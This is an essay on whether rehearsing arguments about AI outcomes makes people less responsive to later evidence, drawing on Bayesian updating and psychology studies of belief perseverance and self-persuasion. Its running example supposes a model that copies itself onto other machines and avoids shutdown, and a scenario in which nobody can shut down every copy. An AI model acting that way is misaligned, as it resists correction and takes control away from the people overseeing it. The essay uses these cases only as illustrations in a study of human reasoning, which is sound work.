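# Whether rehearsing abstract arguments about AI outcomes hardens later resistance to evidence

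## The question and how hardening would be measured

People who think about advanced artificial intelligence spend much of their time on things that haven't happened. They ask whether AI could cause human extinction, whether people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves, and whether AI succession, the replacement of humans by AI systems as the main force shaping the future, would be a disaster or an achievement. Evidence on these questions has lately been arriving fast, but many people settled on a position well before most of it came in. Psychologists have shown that producing arguments for a view can shift the arguer toward it. Whether it also makes the arguer respond less to later evidence is a separate question that is harder to test.

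Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views in the spring of 2023. After eight weeks, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the "concerned" group and 0.12% among the "skeptics". Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

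Two invented people, Ruth and Omar, hold those median views. Ruth, at 20%, spends a month arguing that advanced AI will probably end humanity, which is a stronger claim than she believes. Omar, at 0.12%, spends the same month arguing that AI will stay a tool. Both then learn that an independent testing group has reported that a new model can copy itself onto other machines and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question. Whether such a finding would appear before 2030 was among the strongest they identified for either camp.

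Ruth and Omar should both take it as bad news. How far should each change their view, and how could an onlooker tell whether the month of arguing had made either of them slower to do so?

### Rehearsal, position shift and hardening

Rehearsal means explaining, arguing for, stating or repeating a position without receiving new evidence. In the mildest form, a person explains how an outcome could come about without claiming that it will. In the next, she argues a side that somebody else assigned, as in a school debate. She may then state a view as her own, repeat it over weeks or years, and finally defend it against someone who disagrees. Each step tends to commit her more strongly to the view. Defending a view is the hardest form to keep free of new evidence, because the objections she hears may contain some.

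Rehearsal could cause a position shift, which is a change in what a person believes or how strongly they believe it. It could also cause hardening, which means that later evidence moves the person less than it otherwise would have. Ruth could go from 20% to 40% over her month and still respond to the new finding exactly as she would have before. She could also finish the month where she began, at 20%, and hardly respond to the finding. An interviewer who asked only for her current estimate would notice the position shift but miss the hardening.

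The definition includes the words "caused by rehearsal" because people who volunteer to argue about AI for a month may already be stubborn or unusually well read. Either trait could make them slow to change their minds, even without the arguing.

### How far evidence should move a person

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer to how far Ruth and Omar should move, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then

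odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that would turn up equally often either way has a ratio of 1 and should move nobody.

Suppose the report of a self-copying model is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. Ruth's odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises her probability by 23 percentage points, to about 43%. Omar's odds go from about 1:832 to about 1:277, which raises his probability by about a quarter of a percentage point, from 0.12% to about 0.36%. Both gave the finding the same weight, since each tripled their odds, but comparing them in percentage points makes Omar look immovable.

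A fairer measure uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

sensitivity to evidence = (log odds after − log odds before) ÷ log(likelihood ratio)

A perfect Bayesian scores 1, someone who ignores the evidence scores 0, and someone who overreacts scores above 1. A negative score means the person moved in the wrong direction. If Ruth had moved only from 20% to 30%, she would have scored about 0.49, half of Omar's score, even though her move would have been about forty times as large as his in percentage points.

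The same thing shows up in a calculation by Rosenberg and colleagues, who use two hypothetical forecasters to illustrate a good crux. The worried forecaster starts at a 25% chance of catastrophe and would drop to 6.2% if a certain event occurred, a fall of almost 19 percentage points. The skeptical forecaster starts at 1% and would rise to 3.37% after a different event, a gain of under 2.5 points. The worried forecaster's move is about eight times as large in percentage points. But the worried forecaster's odds would fall by a factor of about 5 and the skeptical forecaster's would rise by a factor of about 3.5, so on the log-odds scale the worried forecaster's move is only about 1.3 times as large.

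The log scale needs fine-grained answers at the low end, but many surveys collect whole percentages. Such a survey would not show Omar's full Bayesian update, since both 0.12% and 0.36% round to zero.

A score below 1 doesn't by itself show hardening, because people who haven't rehearsed any arguments often score below 1 too. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) gave participants a series of signals about whether political statements were true and told them that the signals were right three times out of four. The likelihood ratio was therefore 3 for a "true" signal and one third for a "false" one. Hill paid participants in a way that rewarded honest probabilities and compared their answers with Bayes' rule. They moved about 73% as far as the rule required. For Ruth, a score of 0.73 would mean going from 20% to 36% instead of 43%.

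Hill also found some bias. When a signal agreed with what participants already thought, their learning was statistically indistinguishable from Bayes' rule, but they learned less than the rule prescribes when a signal disagreed. Still, people with opposite starting views moved toward the truth and toward each other. This caution was not unique to politics. The same participants were even more cautious when the signals concerned their own scores on an IQ quiz, and in a second experiment people were somewhat less cautious about an abstract fact.

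The normal score also depends on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one richer in spades and the other in diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. People updated their beliefs too little when the decks differed a lot and too much when they were nearly alike, with the switch at a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. For very weak signals, they treated the card as about twice as informative as it was. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can usually tell which conclusion the evidence supports but are unsure how strongly, so they assume a moderate strength. They found the same pattern among basketball fans judging who would win a game, and in sports betting and stock option prices.

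News about AI seems to fit that explanation. Most readers can see that a self-copying model is bad news but would struggle to say whether the ratio should be 1.2 or 12. So there is no single score to expect from an unhardened person. A score of 0.7 may be ordinary for strong evidence but would be odd for weak evidence. The only useful baseline is how other people respond to the same evidence.

### When a small update is reasonable

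Sometimes a person is right to barely change her beliefs in response to evidence. The simplest case is when she already expected it. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She is 90% sure that some model will soon copy itself and avoid shutdown, and thinks this is 98% likely if the world is heading for catastrophe. When a report confirms that it has happened, Bayes' rule raises her estimate of catastrophe to only about 22%. Her beliefs were still open to evidence, because her estimate should have dropped to 4% if the expected finding had failed to appear. A critic who saw only the small change would call her rigid, so the critic would also need to ask what she had expected beforehand.

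The amount of evidence a person has already seen also matters. A newcomer and an experienced auditor might both think that a certain kind of attack gets past a new AI model's safeguards 20% of the time, though the newcomer has seen little evidence and the auditor has a long record. Statisticians often represent beliefs like these with a beta distribution, which spreads a person's confidence over every possible success rate. Its two parameters work like counts of past successes and failures, and the best estimate is the success count divided by the total.

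Give the newcomer Beta(2, 8) and the auditor Beta(20, 80). Two out of ten and twenty out of a hundred are both 20%, so a survey would record the same answer from each. Now they watch five fresh attacks, and all five succeed. Updating means adding the new results to the old counts:

- newcomer: (2 + 5) ÷ (10 + 5) = 7/15, about 47%
- auditor: (20 + 5) ÷ (100 + 5) = 25/105, about 24%

The newcomer's estimate more than doubles and the auditor's rises by only four points, but both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. For the claim that the next attack will succeed, the five successes amount to a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for the newcomer and 1.25 for the auditor. Measured against their own ratios, both score exactly 1. An outsider who applied the newcomer's ratio to everyone would give the auditor a score of about 0.18 and wrongly conclude that years in the job had closed the auditor's mind.

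In these terms, hardening means that rehearsal has the same effect as extra past data, even though no data came in. Suppose the newcomer spends a month writing essays on why such attacks usually fail, without watching any attacks or reading any results, and still says 20% at the end. If the five successes then raise the newcomer's estimate only to 24%, the essays have had the same effect as ninety additional past trials.

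A firmer view after a month of writing is not necessarily a mistake. The writer might recall cases she had never put together, or notice that two of her beliefs imply a third, and so have good grounds for a firmer view without learning anything new from outside. The definition of hardening includes such cases because it concerns only how far later evidence moves a person, not whether a smaller shift is justified. But it is hard to see how essay-writing alone could supply grounds equal to ninety trials. A more common complication is that people who argue for a month also read for a month, and what they read is real evidence. If Ruth had spent her month reading a hundred safety evaluations, her firmer view would have been justified.

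### An experiment that would answer the question

Outside the laboratory, a small change in belief could come from hardening, long experience, having expected the news, or a sincere judgment that the finding is weak evidence. Hill points out that any pattern of learning is compatible with Bayes' rule unless a researcher measures or assumes how probable each person thinks the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. This flexibility allows for rational accounts of polarization, in which careful reasoners move apart on the same data because their background beliefs differ.

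A two-stage experiment avoids most of these problems. In the first stage, researchers recruit a large number of people, give them all the same short briefing on AI, and randomly divide them into two groups. One group spends an hour explaining and arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't. The other spends the hour writing with equal effort about something unrelated. Nobody sees new material during that hour. In the second stage, everyone reads the same finding and gives an estimate, and the researchers compare how far the two groups' estimates moved.

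Random assignment means the researchers don't need to know the correct likelihood ratio for the finding. If L is the log of that ratio, the group that rehearsed moves on average by its own sensitivity times L, and the comparison group moves by its own sensitivity times L. Dividing one movement by the other cancels L. If the rehearsers moved half as far, their sensitivity is half that of the comparison group, whether the correct ratio was 1.2 or 12. Auditors, newcomers, people who saw the finding coming and people who distrust the testing group will appear in both groups in about equal numbers, so none of them can produce the difference. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of rehearsal, though it doesn't show whether either group moved as far as it should have.

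Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that political scientists now mostly agree on a similar point about their own subject, which is that an experimenter has to manipulate what partisans want to be true in order to separate wishful thinking from honest updating. Watching how partisans respond to news isn't enough, because they also differ in what they already believe.

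The experiment would be much more informative if it distinguished hardening from a shift in position, which can look the same. If rehearsal moves someone from Beta(2, 8) to Beta(4, 6), her estimate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the weight behind it stays at ten trials. Five successes would then take her to 60%, which in log odds is only about two thirds of the move she would have made from 20%. She looks hardened, although her belief rests on no more past data than before. Random assignment can't fix this because the rehearsal itself produces the different starting points, but testing people with evidence in both directions can. Five failures would move her further in log odds than they would have from 20%, whereas someone who had gone to Beta(20, 80) would move less in response to both successes and failures. Researchers should therefore show half of each group a finding that supports the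 rehearsed position and the other half a finding that contradicts it. Alternatively, they could use Hill's signals of known reliability, for which the correct move in log odds is the same wherever a person starts.

Another refinement is to add a group that receives no finding, which would show how much of the movement is drift. Estimates can drift on their own, often toward the middle, as people forget what they thought before. If someone starts at 20%, keeps only nine tenths of her original log odds, and then responds perfectly to a likelihood ratio of 3, she will end at 46% and score 1.13. If rehearsal only helped her remember her starting view, her score would fall to 1, which would look like hardening.

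To measure how far people's views move, researchers want to ask for those views both before and after the evidence. But stating a view might itself harden people. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) found that participants asked to write down an estimate before receiving more information ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs. If the first question hardens everyone a little, the comparison group will be hardened too, and the experiment will understate the effect of rehearsal.

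Evidence from survey research is more reassuring. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested designs that ask the same question before and after a treatment and found a large gain in precision with little or no bias. Many researchers adopted the practice as a result, but Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw point out in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* that the shift rested on that one study until their own replication. The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, since a quick answer on an opinion scale probably commits a person less than a written numerical estimate. The safest design for a study of hardening asks only half of each group for a first estimate. Because people are assigned at random, those answers also show roughly where the other half began.

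*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023), a guide to studies that give people facts and track their beliefs, lists experimenter demand among the problems to plan for. Experimenter demand occurs when participants try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. For example, someone who has just spent an hour arguing at a researcher's request that AI will cause extinction may feel that backing down would be impolite. Paying participants for accuracy helps, but a study can't wait until 2100 to pay for a correct prediction, so the paid questions would have to concern something that resolves within months.

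The experiment must also be able to detect the opposite of hardening, because a personal stake can make people more responsive to evidence. In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2019), participants bought any three of six identical goods, so which ones they owned was effectively random. Over 15 rounds, each good's price rose or fell with a fixed unknown probability, which participants estimated for all six goods in every round. They reacted more strongly to price changes in the goods they owned, becoming more optimistic after a rise and more pessimistic after a fall than they did about goods they didn't own. Simple attachment would instead lead owners to discount bad news about their own goods. For the unowned goods, participants' learning was close to Bayesian.

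Attention appears to be the reason. When Hartzmark and colleagues asked a separate group only about the goods they didn't own, that group overreacted to news about those goods too. An opinion about extinction differs from a share in an imaginary good, and no one's standing among friends depended on the share. Still, a month of arguing about AI would very likely make Ruth pay closer attention to AI news, and that could raise her sensitivity by as much as her commitment lowers it.

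Much of the existing research doesn't use such a design, usually because it measures only position shift. Four versions of Ruth show why that matters. All four start at 20%, spend the month arguing for catastrophe, and then see evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of one third. For simplicity, a Ruth who hasn't hardened scores 1 and a hardened Ruth scores 0.5.

| What the month did | Estimate after the month | Estimate after the contrary evidence | Sensitivity |
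|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% | 1 |
| Position shift | 40% | 18% | 1 |
| Hardening | 20% | 13% | 0.5 |
| Position shift and hardening | 40% | 28% | 0.5 |

A researcher who collects estimates only at the end of the month can't tell the hardened Ruth, at 20%, from the Ruth whom the month didn't affect. Collecting estimates only after the contrary evidence can also mislead. The Ruth who merely shifted ends at 18% and the hardened Ruth at 13%, so the one who shifted would seem more stubborn even though she gave the evidence its full weight. To tell the four Ruths apart, the researcher needs estimates from before and after the evidence, though a group average can stand in for the earlier one. In many studies of explaining and arguing, participants write an explanation or make a speech and then report what they now believe, but never receive contrary evidence in a second stage.

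## Explaining how an outcome could happen

The explanation effect is a rise in how likely someone judges an outcome to be after explaining how it could happen. Suppose a friend asks Ruth to explain how AI might cause human extinction, which is the mildest form of rehearsal. She takes the outcome as given and works backwards to causes that could produce it. She joins them into a story in which a company gives a capable model access to its servers, the model copies itself elsewhere, and nobody manages to shut down every copy. A week later, somebody asks how likely she thinks extinction is. She gives a higher number than she would have given before the explanation, because she thinks of her story at once but not of the many ways events could go differently.

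Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz found in 1977 that explaining why an event might happen made people think it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. As Hirt and Markman (1995) recount in *Multiple Explanation*, participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained in writing why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Other researchers found the same effect with elections, sporting events and people's own prospects. For example, participants who explained why they might succeed at a coming anagram task thought success more likely.

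Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining how it could happen. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates, before the 1976 US presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win–loss record. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some participants to explain the event they imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of participants who only imagined it.

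### When someone withdraws the evidence

These experiments measured only position shift, since nobody received evidence after explaining or imagining. Research on belief perseverance, the survival of a belief after the evidence that produced it is withdrawn, comes closer to measuring hardening. Withdrawal is convenient for experimenters because the correct response is usually clear. Suppose a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves Ruth from 20% to 43%, then turns out to be a forgery. She should go back to 20%. If she stops at 33%, she has given up only 37% of the movement, measured in log odds.

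The early experiments concerned people's views of themselves. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told each participant that she had done well or badly, then revealed that they had chosen the result at random beforehand. Participants understood this, but the false scores still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. Observers who had watched the session and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions. When the experimenters also explained belief perseverance, participants generally dropped the false views of themselves.

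Because people may cling to beliefs about themselves for emotional reasons, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, asked whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, a question their participants had little reason to care about. In their first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had answered five dilemmas, each with a risky and a cautious option. For half of the students the successful firefighter favored risk, and for the other half he favored caution. Every student then wrote a page explaining the relationship between attitude to risk and success. Two thirds of them next learned that the experimenters had invented the evidence, that other students had received evidence for the opposite relationship, and that the experimenters didn't know which was true.

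The students then estimated what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' answers would be risky. Ten control students who had read no cases expected successful firefighters to give more risky answers, by 25.5 percentage points. Among students who never learned that the cases were fictitious, the expected difference was 51.8 points for those whose cases favored risk and −14.2 for those whose cases favored caution, a gap of 66 points. Among students who did learn this, the differences were 36.0 and −1.3, which left a gap of 37 points when there should have been none.

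The drop after debriefing was not statistically significant when Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures, so they write that the beliefs survived "virtually intact". That seems too strong, because the groups that heard no debriefing had only ten students each and a real drop could easily have gone undetected. On this measure, more than two fifths of the gap had disappeared.

The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing an explanation made a difference. A third of the students wrote one and were then debriefed, a third were debriefed without writing one, and a third did neither. This time the experimenters told the debriefed students that both cases were entirely fictitious. The table shows the gap between students whose cases favored risk and students whose cases favored caution.

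| Measure | No explanation, no debriefing | Explanation, then debriefing | Debriefing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated difference in risky answers (percentage points) | 111 | 74 | 54 |
| The same for five new dilemmas (percentage points) | 81 | 68 | 36 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (largest possible gap 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Students who hadn't written anything kept some of the belief, but those who had written an explanation kept more. The difference was statistically significant for the three measures together, but not for the measure in the first row alone. The kind of explanation may also have mattered. In the first experiment, some students gave a general reason, such as that a firefighter must brave danger to save people from a burning building. Others only restated that the better firefighter had chosen more of the risky options. Students who gave a general reason held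 on to the belief more strongly. The second experiment showed a weaker, non-significant trend in the same direction.

The students could describe the debriefing accurately and didn't suspect another trick, but they thought it had little bearing on what was true of firefighters. One student whose cases had favored risk warned the experimenters that it would be "impossible to convince anybody" of the opposite. The effect also outlasts the task. According to Hirt and Markman, Anderson found in 1983 that people still had more confidence in a theory a week after explaining it.

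### Whether explaining made people less responsive

In the table, students who had written an explanation ended up further from where they should have been, which could mean that writing it hardened them against the debriefing. It could also mean that writing the explanation strengthened their belief beforehand, and that the debriefing then removed everything the cases had contributed but left what the writing had added. In that case, the students would have shifted position before the debriefing and then responded fully to the withdrawal of the cases.

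The second experiment can't rule this out, because it had no group that wrote explanations and never heard that the cases were fictitious. The first experiment did, and the gap in that group was 66 points, compared with 111 in the second experiment among students who had neither written explanations nor heard that the cases were fictitious. So these results give no sign that writing strengthened the initial belief, although a comparison of such small groups across two experiments is weak evidence.

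Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, compared people who wrote their own explanation of an outcome with people who read one that he supplied. After he discredited the outcome, the writers held on to their belief more than the readers did, even when the supplied explanations were better than the ones people wrote for themselves. This difference didn't appear when the outcome wasn't discredited. Davies found the same advantage for self-written explanations when the outcomes were hypothetical from the start. With both discredited and hypothetical outcomes, the writers also came up with fewer reasons against the outcome than the readers did.

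Hardening would produce similar beliefs beforehand and a smaller response to the withdrawal, so this is the best evidence for it among the explanation experiments. But someone who believes that an outcome really happened doesn't need an explanation to judge it likely. A difference between the writers and the readers could therefore have existed all along and become visible only when the outcome was in doubt. The experiment also compared writing with reading, so it doesn't show how either group would have differed from people who had no explanation.

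### Ease of recall or a temporary assumption

The usual account of the explanation effect relies on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. The habit works reasonably well, because common things are usually easy to recall. But explaining an outcome makes the arguments for it easier to recall, however common or rare the outcome is, and people don't correct for that.

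Koehler proposed a different account in a 1991 review of experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. To explain how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. This assumption changes how they frame the problem, what information they search for and how they judge the evidence, in ways that favor the assumed hypothesis over its rivals. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should therefore raise their confidence in it, whether or not they write an explanation.

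Both accounts fit Carroll's election experiment. Imagining a Carter victory makes it easier to imagine again later, and it also requires a person to suppose for a moment that Carter has won. The two accounts differ on what should happen when new evidence arrives. If ease of recall is the only cause, Ruth's explanation raises her starting estimate but gives her no particular reason to discount the next report. If Koehler is right and she reads the report while still assuming her scenario, she will probably overestimate the importance of news that a model copied itself and treat news that a model accepted shutdown as a detail. His account predicts hardening against contrary evidence, at least for as long as the assumption lasts.

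They also differ on what happens when reasons are hard to recall. In two experiments reported in *Belief Perseverance*, participants listed either a few or many reasons for an outcome. Those who listed many reasons for the outcome they had heard about rated it less likely after the debriefing than those who listed a few, and they showed no belief perseverance. Listing many reasons for an alternative outcome left people more attached to the original one. These results make sense if people take the difficulty of finding a tenth reason as a sign that the case is weak. Koehler's account doesn't predict them, because someone who lists ten reasons spends longer assuming that the outcome is true and so should find it more likely.

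Memory for arguments doesn't seem to fully explain why beliefs persist, though. In *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, Anderson, New and Speer (1985) used the firefighter cases again and, after measuring students' beliefs, asked them to write explanations for both possible relationships. Students had more arguments available for the side they believed, but some perseverance remained after the researchers controlled for this statistically. The link between available arguments and belief is also hard to interpret, because students who already believed one side may have found arguments for it more easily.

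Both processes may well operate, perhaps at different times. A temporary assumption would mainly affect how Ruth reads evidence while she writes or discusses her scenario, and ease of recall could keep her estimate high a week later. No experiment described here tested the part of Koehler's account that matters most for hardening. A test would require giving people new, contrary evidence right after they explained an outcome, and again after a delay.

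### Replications and failures

Belief perseverance has also appeared in much larger samples. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 366 people an invented study, with two invented firefighters, that suggested risk-takers do better. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship, the average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55. After the researchers said they had made everything up, it fell only to 5.10, so about two thirds of the shift remained. They counted 68.5% of participants as showing belief perseverance, but the averages are more informative because the threshold was a shift of 0.2 points, which some people would meet through random variation in their answers.

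Prior opinions offer some protection against misinformation. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024), 876 people, many of whom already had a view on the subject, read a fabricated article which said that companies with remote workers are more productive. The average opinion moved from 4.08 to 4.82 and fell back to 4.62 after the retraction. The article moved people less than the firefighter materials had, but about 73% of the shift remained, which was no smaller a share than in the firefighter experiment. Someone who already has views about AI might therefore be harder to mislead without being any better at recovering afterwards. Both experiments measured only short-term effects, and neither tested whether writing an explanation beforehand made a belief more persistent. The evidence for that still comes mainly from the older and smaller studies.

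In other settings, debriefing has worked well. For *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers used doctored videos to persuade 20 people that they had performed actions they hadn't. After the debriefing, participants believed in the fake actions no more than in other actions they hadn't performed, although some effect on their memories remained. *Debriefing works* reports a successful retraction after an experiment with fake news, and notes that a debriefing usually has to address the specific false claim. These debriefings may have worked better because a doctored video or a fake story makes a claim about a particular event. People have little left to believe once they learn that the event didn't happen, whereas a general theory about firefighters can still seem true without the two firefighters who suggested it.

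Imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) tested 187 students and found that repeatedly imagining achieving their most important personal goals didn't raise students' estimates of how likely they were to achieve them. By contrast, participants in *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* found future events somewhat more plausible after imagining them often than after imagining them rarely (average ratings of 2.93 and 2.60). The students had probably thought a lot about their goals already, so imagining them again may have added little. If so, the explanation effect should be strongest for newcomers to AI risk and weaker for people like Ruth, who have gone over the same scenarios for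 years.

### From firefighters to AI scenarios

Someone who writes a detailed account of an AI takeover, or of a utopia run by AI, does much the same thing as the participants in 1977. The writer is given an outcome, knows it is hypothetical, and has to find a believable route to it. The self-written explanations in Davies's experiments lasted longest, which suggests that people who write scenarios are more likely to be affected than people who read them. Most scenario writers also spend much longer on the task than a student spends on one page.

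Adding steps to a story makes it easier to picture, but each uncertain step lowers the probability that the whole story will come true. If a takeover scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the full sequence has about a 33% chance. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* distinguishes plausibility from probability for climate change, treating plausibility as partly a matter of whether people can imagine a future and organize it into a narrative. A reader can find an AI scenario plausible in this sense without knowing how probable it is.

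But explaining can also give a person a good reason to raise her estimate. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI system helped people imagine how policy risks could affect their own lives. Participants who imagined a day of satellite disruption noticed connections between satellites, payments, navigation and communication that they hadn't considered. Those connections are real, and someone who had overlooked them was right to take the risk more seriously. Participants also didn't accept every detail they were given. One objected that a 14-month wait for medical care was unrealistic, and others accepted that waits can be long but not that science funding was the cause.

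Anderson, Lepper and Ross make a similar allowance for their students. Even a fictitious case might lead a student to think of a real reason why caution matters in a fire, and she could reasonably keep that reason after learning the case was invented. But the students were assigned cases at random, and the two groups' beliefs moved in opposite directions. The true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than they had first supposed, so one group must have moved the wrong way.

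Students could easily explain either relationship, which also suggests that being able to write a convincing story is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose Ruth's 20% comes from a 50% chance that a workable route to catastrophe exists and a 40% chance that AI would take such a route if it exists. If she checks a route carefully and becomes certain that it works, she should raise her estimate to 40%. If she only writes a story that sounds convincing, she needs to consider how likely she was to manage that without a workable route. Say the chance is 95% if a workable route exists and 80% if none does. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and her estimate should rise only to about 22%.

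Hardening means resisting contrary evidence, which also differs from losing supporting evidence. When Ruth learns that a report was forged, her story about how a model could escape is unaffected because it never depended on the report. Contrary evidence can contradict the story itself. If testers find that new models reliably accept shutdown even when they have the means to resist it, one step in her scenario looks weaker. She may notice this sooner than someone with only a vague fear of AI, because she has written the scenario down. But she may also invent a replacement for that step, and Davies's finding that writers think of fewer contrary reasons suggests that this is a real danger.

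Two experiments suggest that explaining can help people learn from data. In *Integrating Explanation and Evidence in Belief Revision*, Modrek and Kuhn (2024) had a total of 109 adolescents explore a database to check their beliefs about which factors caused an outcome. Some gave explanations before and after looking at the data, some only afterwards, and some not at all. In both experiments, explaining helped participants revise their beliefs, including those who had explained before seeing any data. Because those participants also explained afterwards, the results don't isolate the effect of the earlier explanation, but it evidently didn't prevent them from changing their minds. The database gave participants plenty of cases to check their beliefs against, whereas there are no comparable data on how often advanced AI leads to extinction.

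## Arguing for an assigned side

A person who argues an assigned side has to claim that an outcome will happen, not just explain how it could, but someone else has chosen the claim. Suppose a debating club asks Omar, the skeptic, to argue that an AI catastrophe is coming. After he finds arguments and gives the speech, his private opinion will probably have moved slightly toward it. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, which means coming to believe a position by producing arguments for it. Self-persuasion shifts a person's position, but whether it also hardens that position against later evidence may depend on why the shift happens.

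### Why a speech might persuade the speaker

Irving Janis and Bert King published two early experiments, in 1954 and 1956, in which people improvised speeches for views they disagreed with. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) recounts that the speakers' opinions moved toward the views they argued for, and moved further than the opinions of people who only listened or who read out a prepared speech while concentrating on their delivery. Making up the arguments therefore seemed to matter more than saying them aloud, although people who concentrate on delivery may also take in less of what they read.

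Janis and King thought that the speakers convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. Psychologists later called a version of this idea biased scanning, in which a person who accepts a role looks temporarily for arguments on that side. Suppose Ruth prepares a speech on why AI will end humanity and comes up with four arguments for and one against, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction. If she treats the five as a fair sample of all the arguments, her odds rise by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and her estimate goes from 20% to 46%. If she remembers that she was only looking on one side, her estimate should rise much less.

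People may also trust an argument more because it is their own. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) describes research in which Trouche and colleagues showed people their own arguments as if somebody else had written them. People could then readily see flaws in arguments they had made. The researchers adapted the method from experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographs and then received the other one. Many didn't notice the switch and explained why they preferred the photograph they had rejected.

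The third explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own attitudes. Festinger and Carlsmith had male Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. They offered some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually a hired undergraduate, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards an interviewer asked all the students how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 for students who hadn't told anyone the tasks were fun, +1.35 for those paid $1 and −0.05 for those paid $20.

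In Festinger and Carlsmith's theory, the amount of dissonance depends on D ÷ (D + C), where D stands for the thoughts that conflict with what a person said and C for the thoughts that justify saying it. Twenty dollars adds a lot to C, so a student who received it could tell himself he had lied for the money. A student with one dollar had a weaker excuse and could feel better by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad. The researchers also recorded the conversations and had independent raters score them. The students who received $20 scored slightly higher on every rating, so the $1 students hadn't changed their minds by making a better case. But each group had only 20 students after the researchers dropped 11 others, some of whom had refused the money or told the next participant the truth.

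The three explanations predict different degrees of hardening. If Ruth has only collected a lopsided set of arguments, hearing the missing ones should correct her view, and she has no reason to discount a new finding. If she overrates arguments because she made them, she will probably be slow to accept a finding that undermines one of them. Dissonance is the most worrying explanation, because evidence against her speech could bring the discomfort back and give her a motive to dismiss that evidence.

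### Writing against one's own view in 39 laboratories

Later dissonance researchers usually varied freedom of choice instead of payment. A student who knows she may refuse has no excuse for arguing against her own view, so she should feel more dissonance, and change her mind more, than a student who is told to do it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main analysis.

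They based the design on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and reported an effect of d = 2.40, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. That is more than five times 0.43, one estimate of the average effect in social psychology.

In most laboratories, students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university, an increase very few of them wanted. Some were first told that taking part was completely voluntary and signed a form saying so. Others were just told to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, instead suggested other issues for a university committee to look into. All then rated their support for higher fees from 1 to 9, and most had answered the same question at least a week earlier.

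| What students wrote | Support before | Support after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees, free to refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Arguments for higher fees, instructed | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Suggestions on other issues, free to refuse | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

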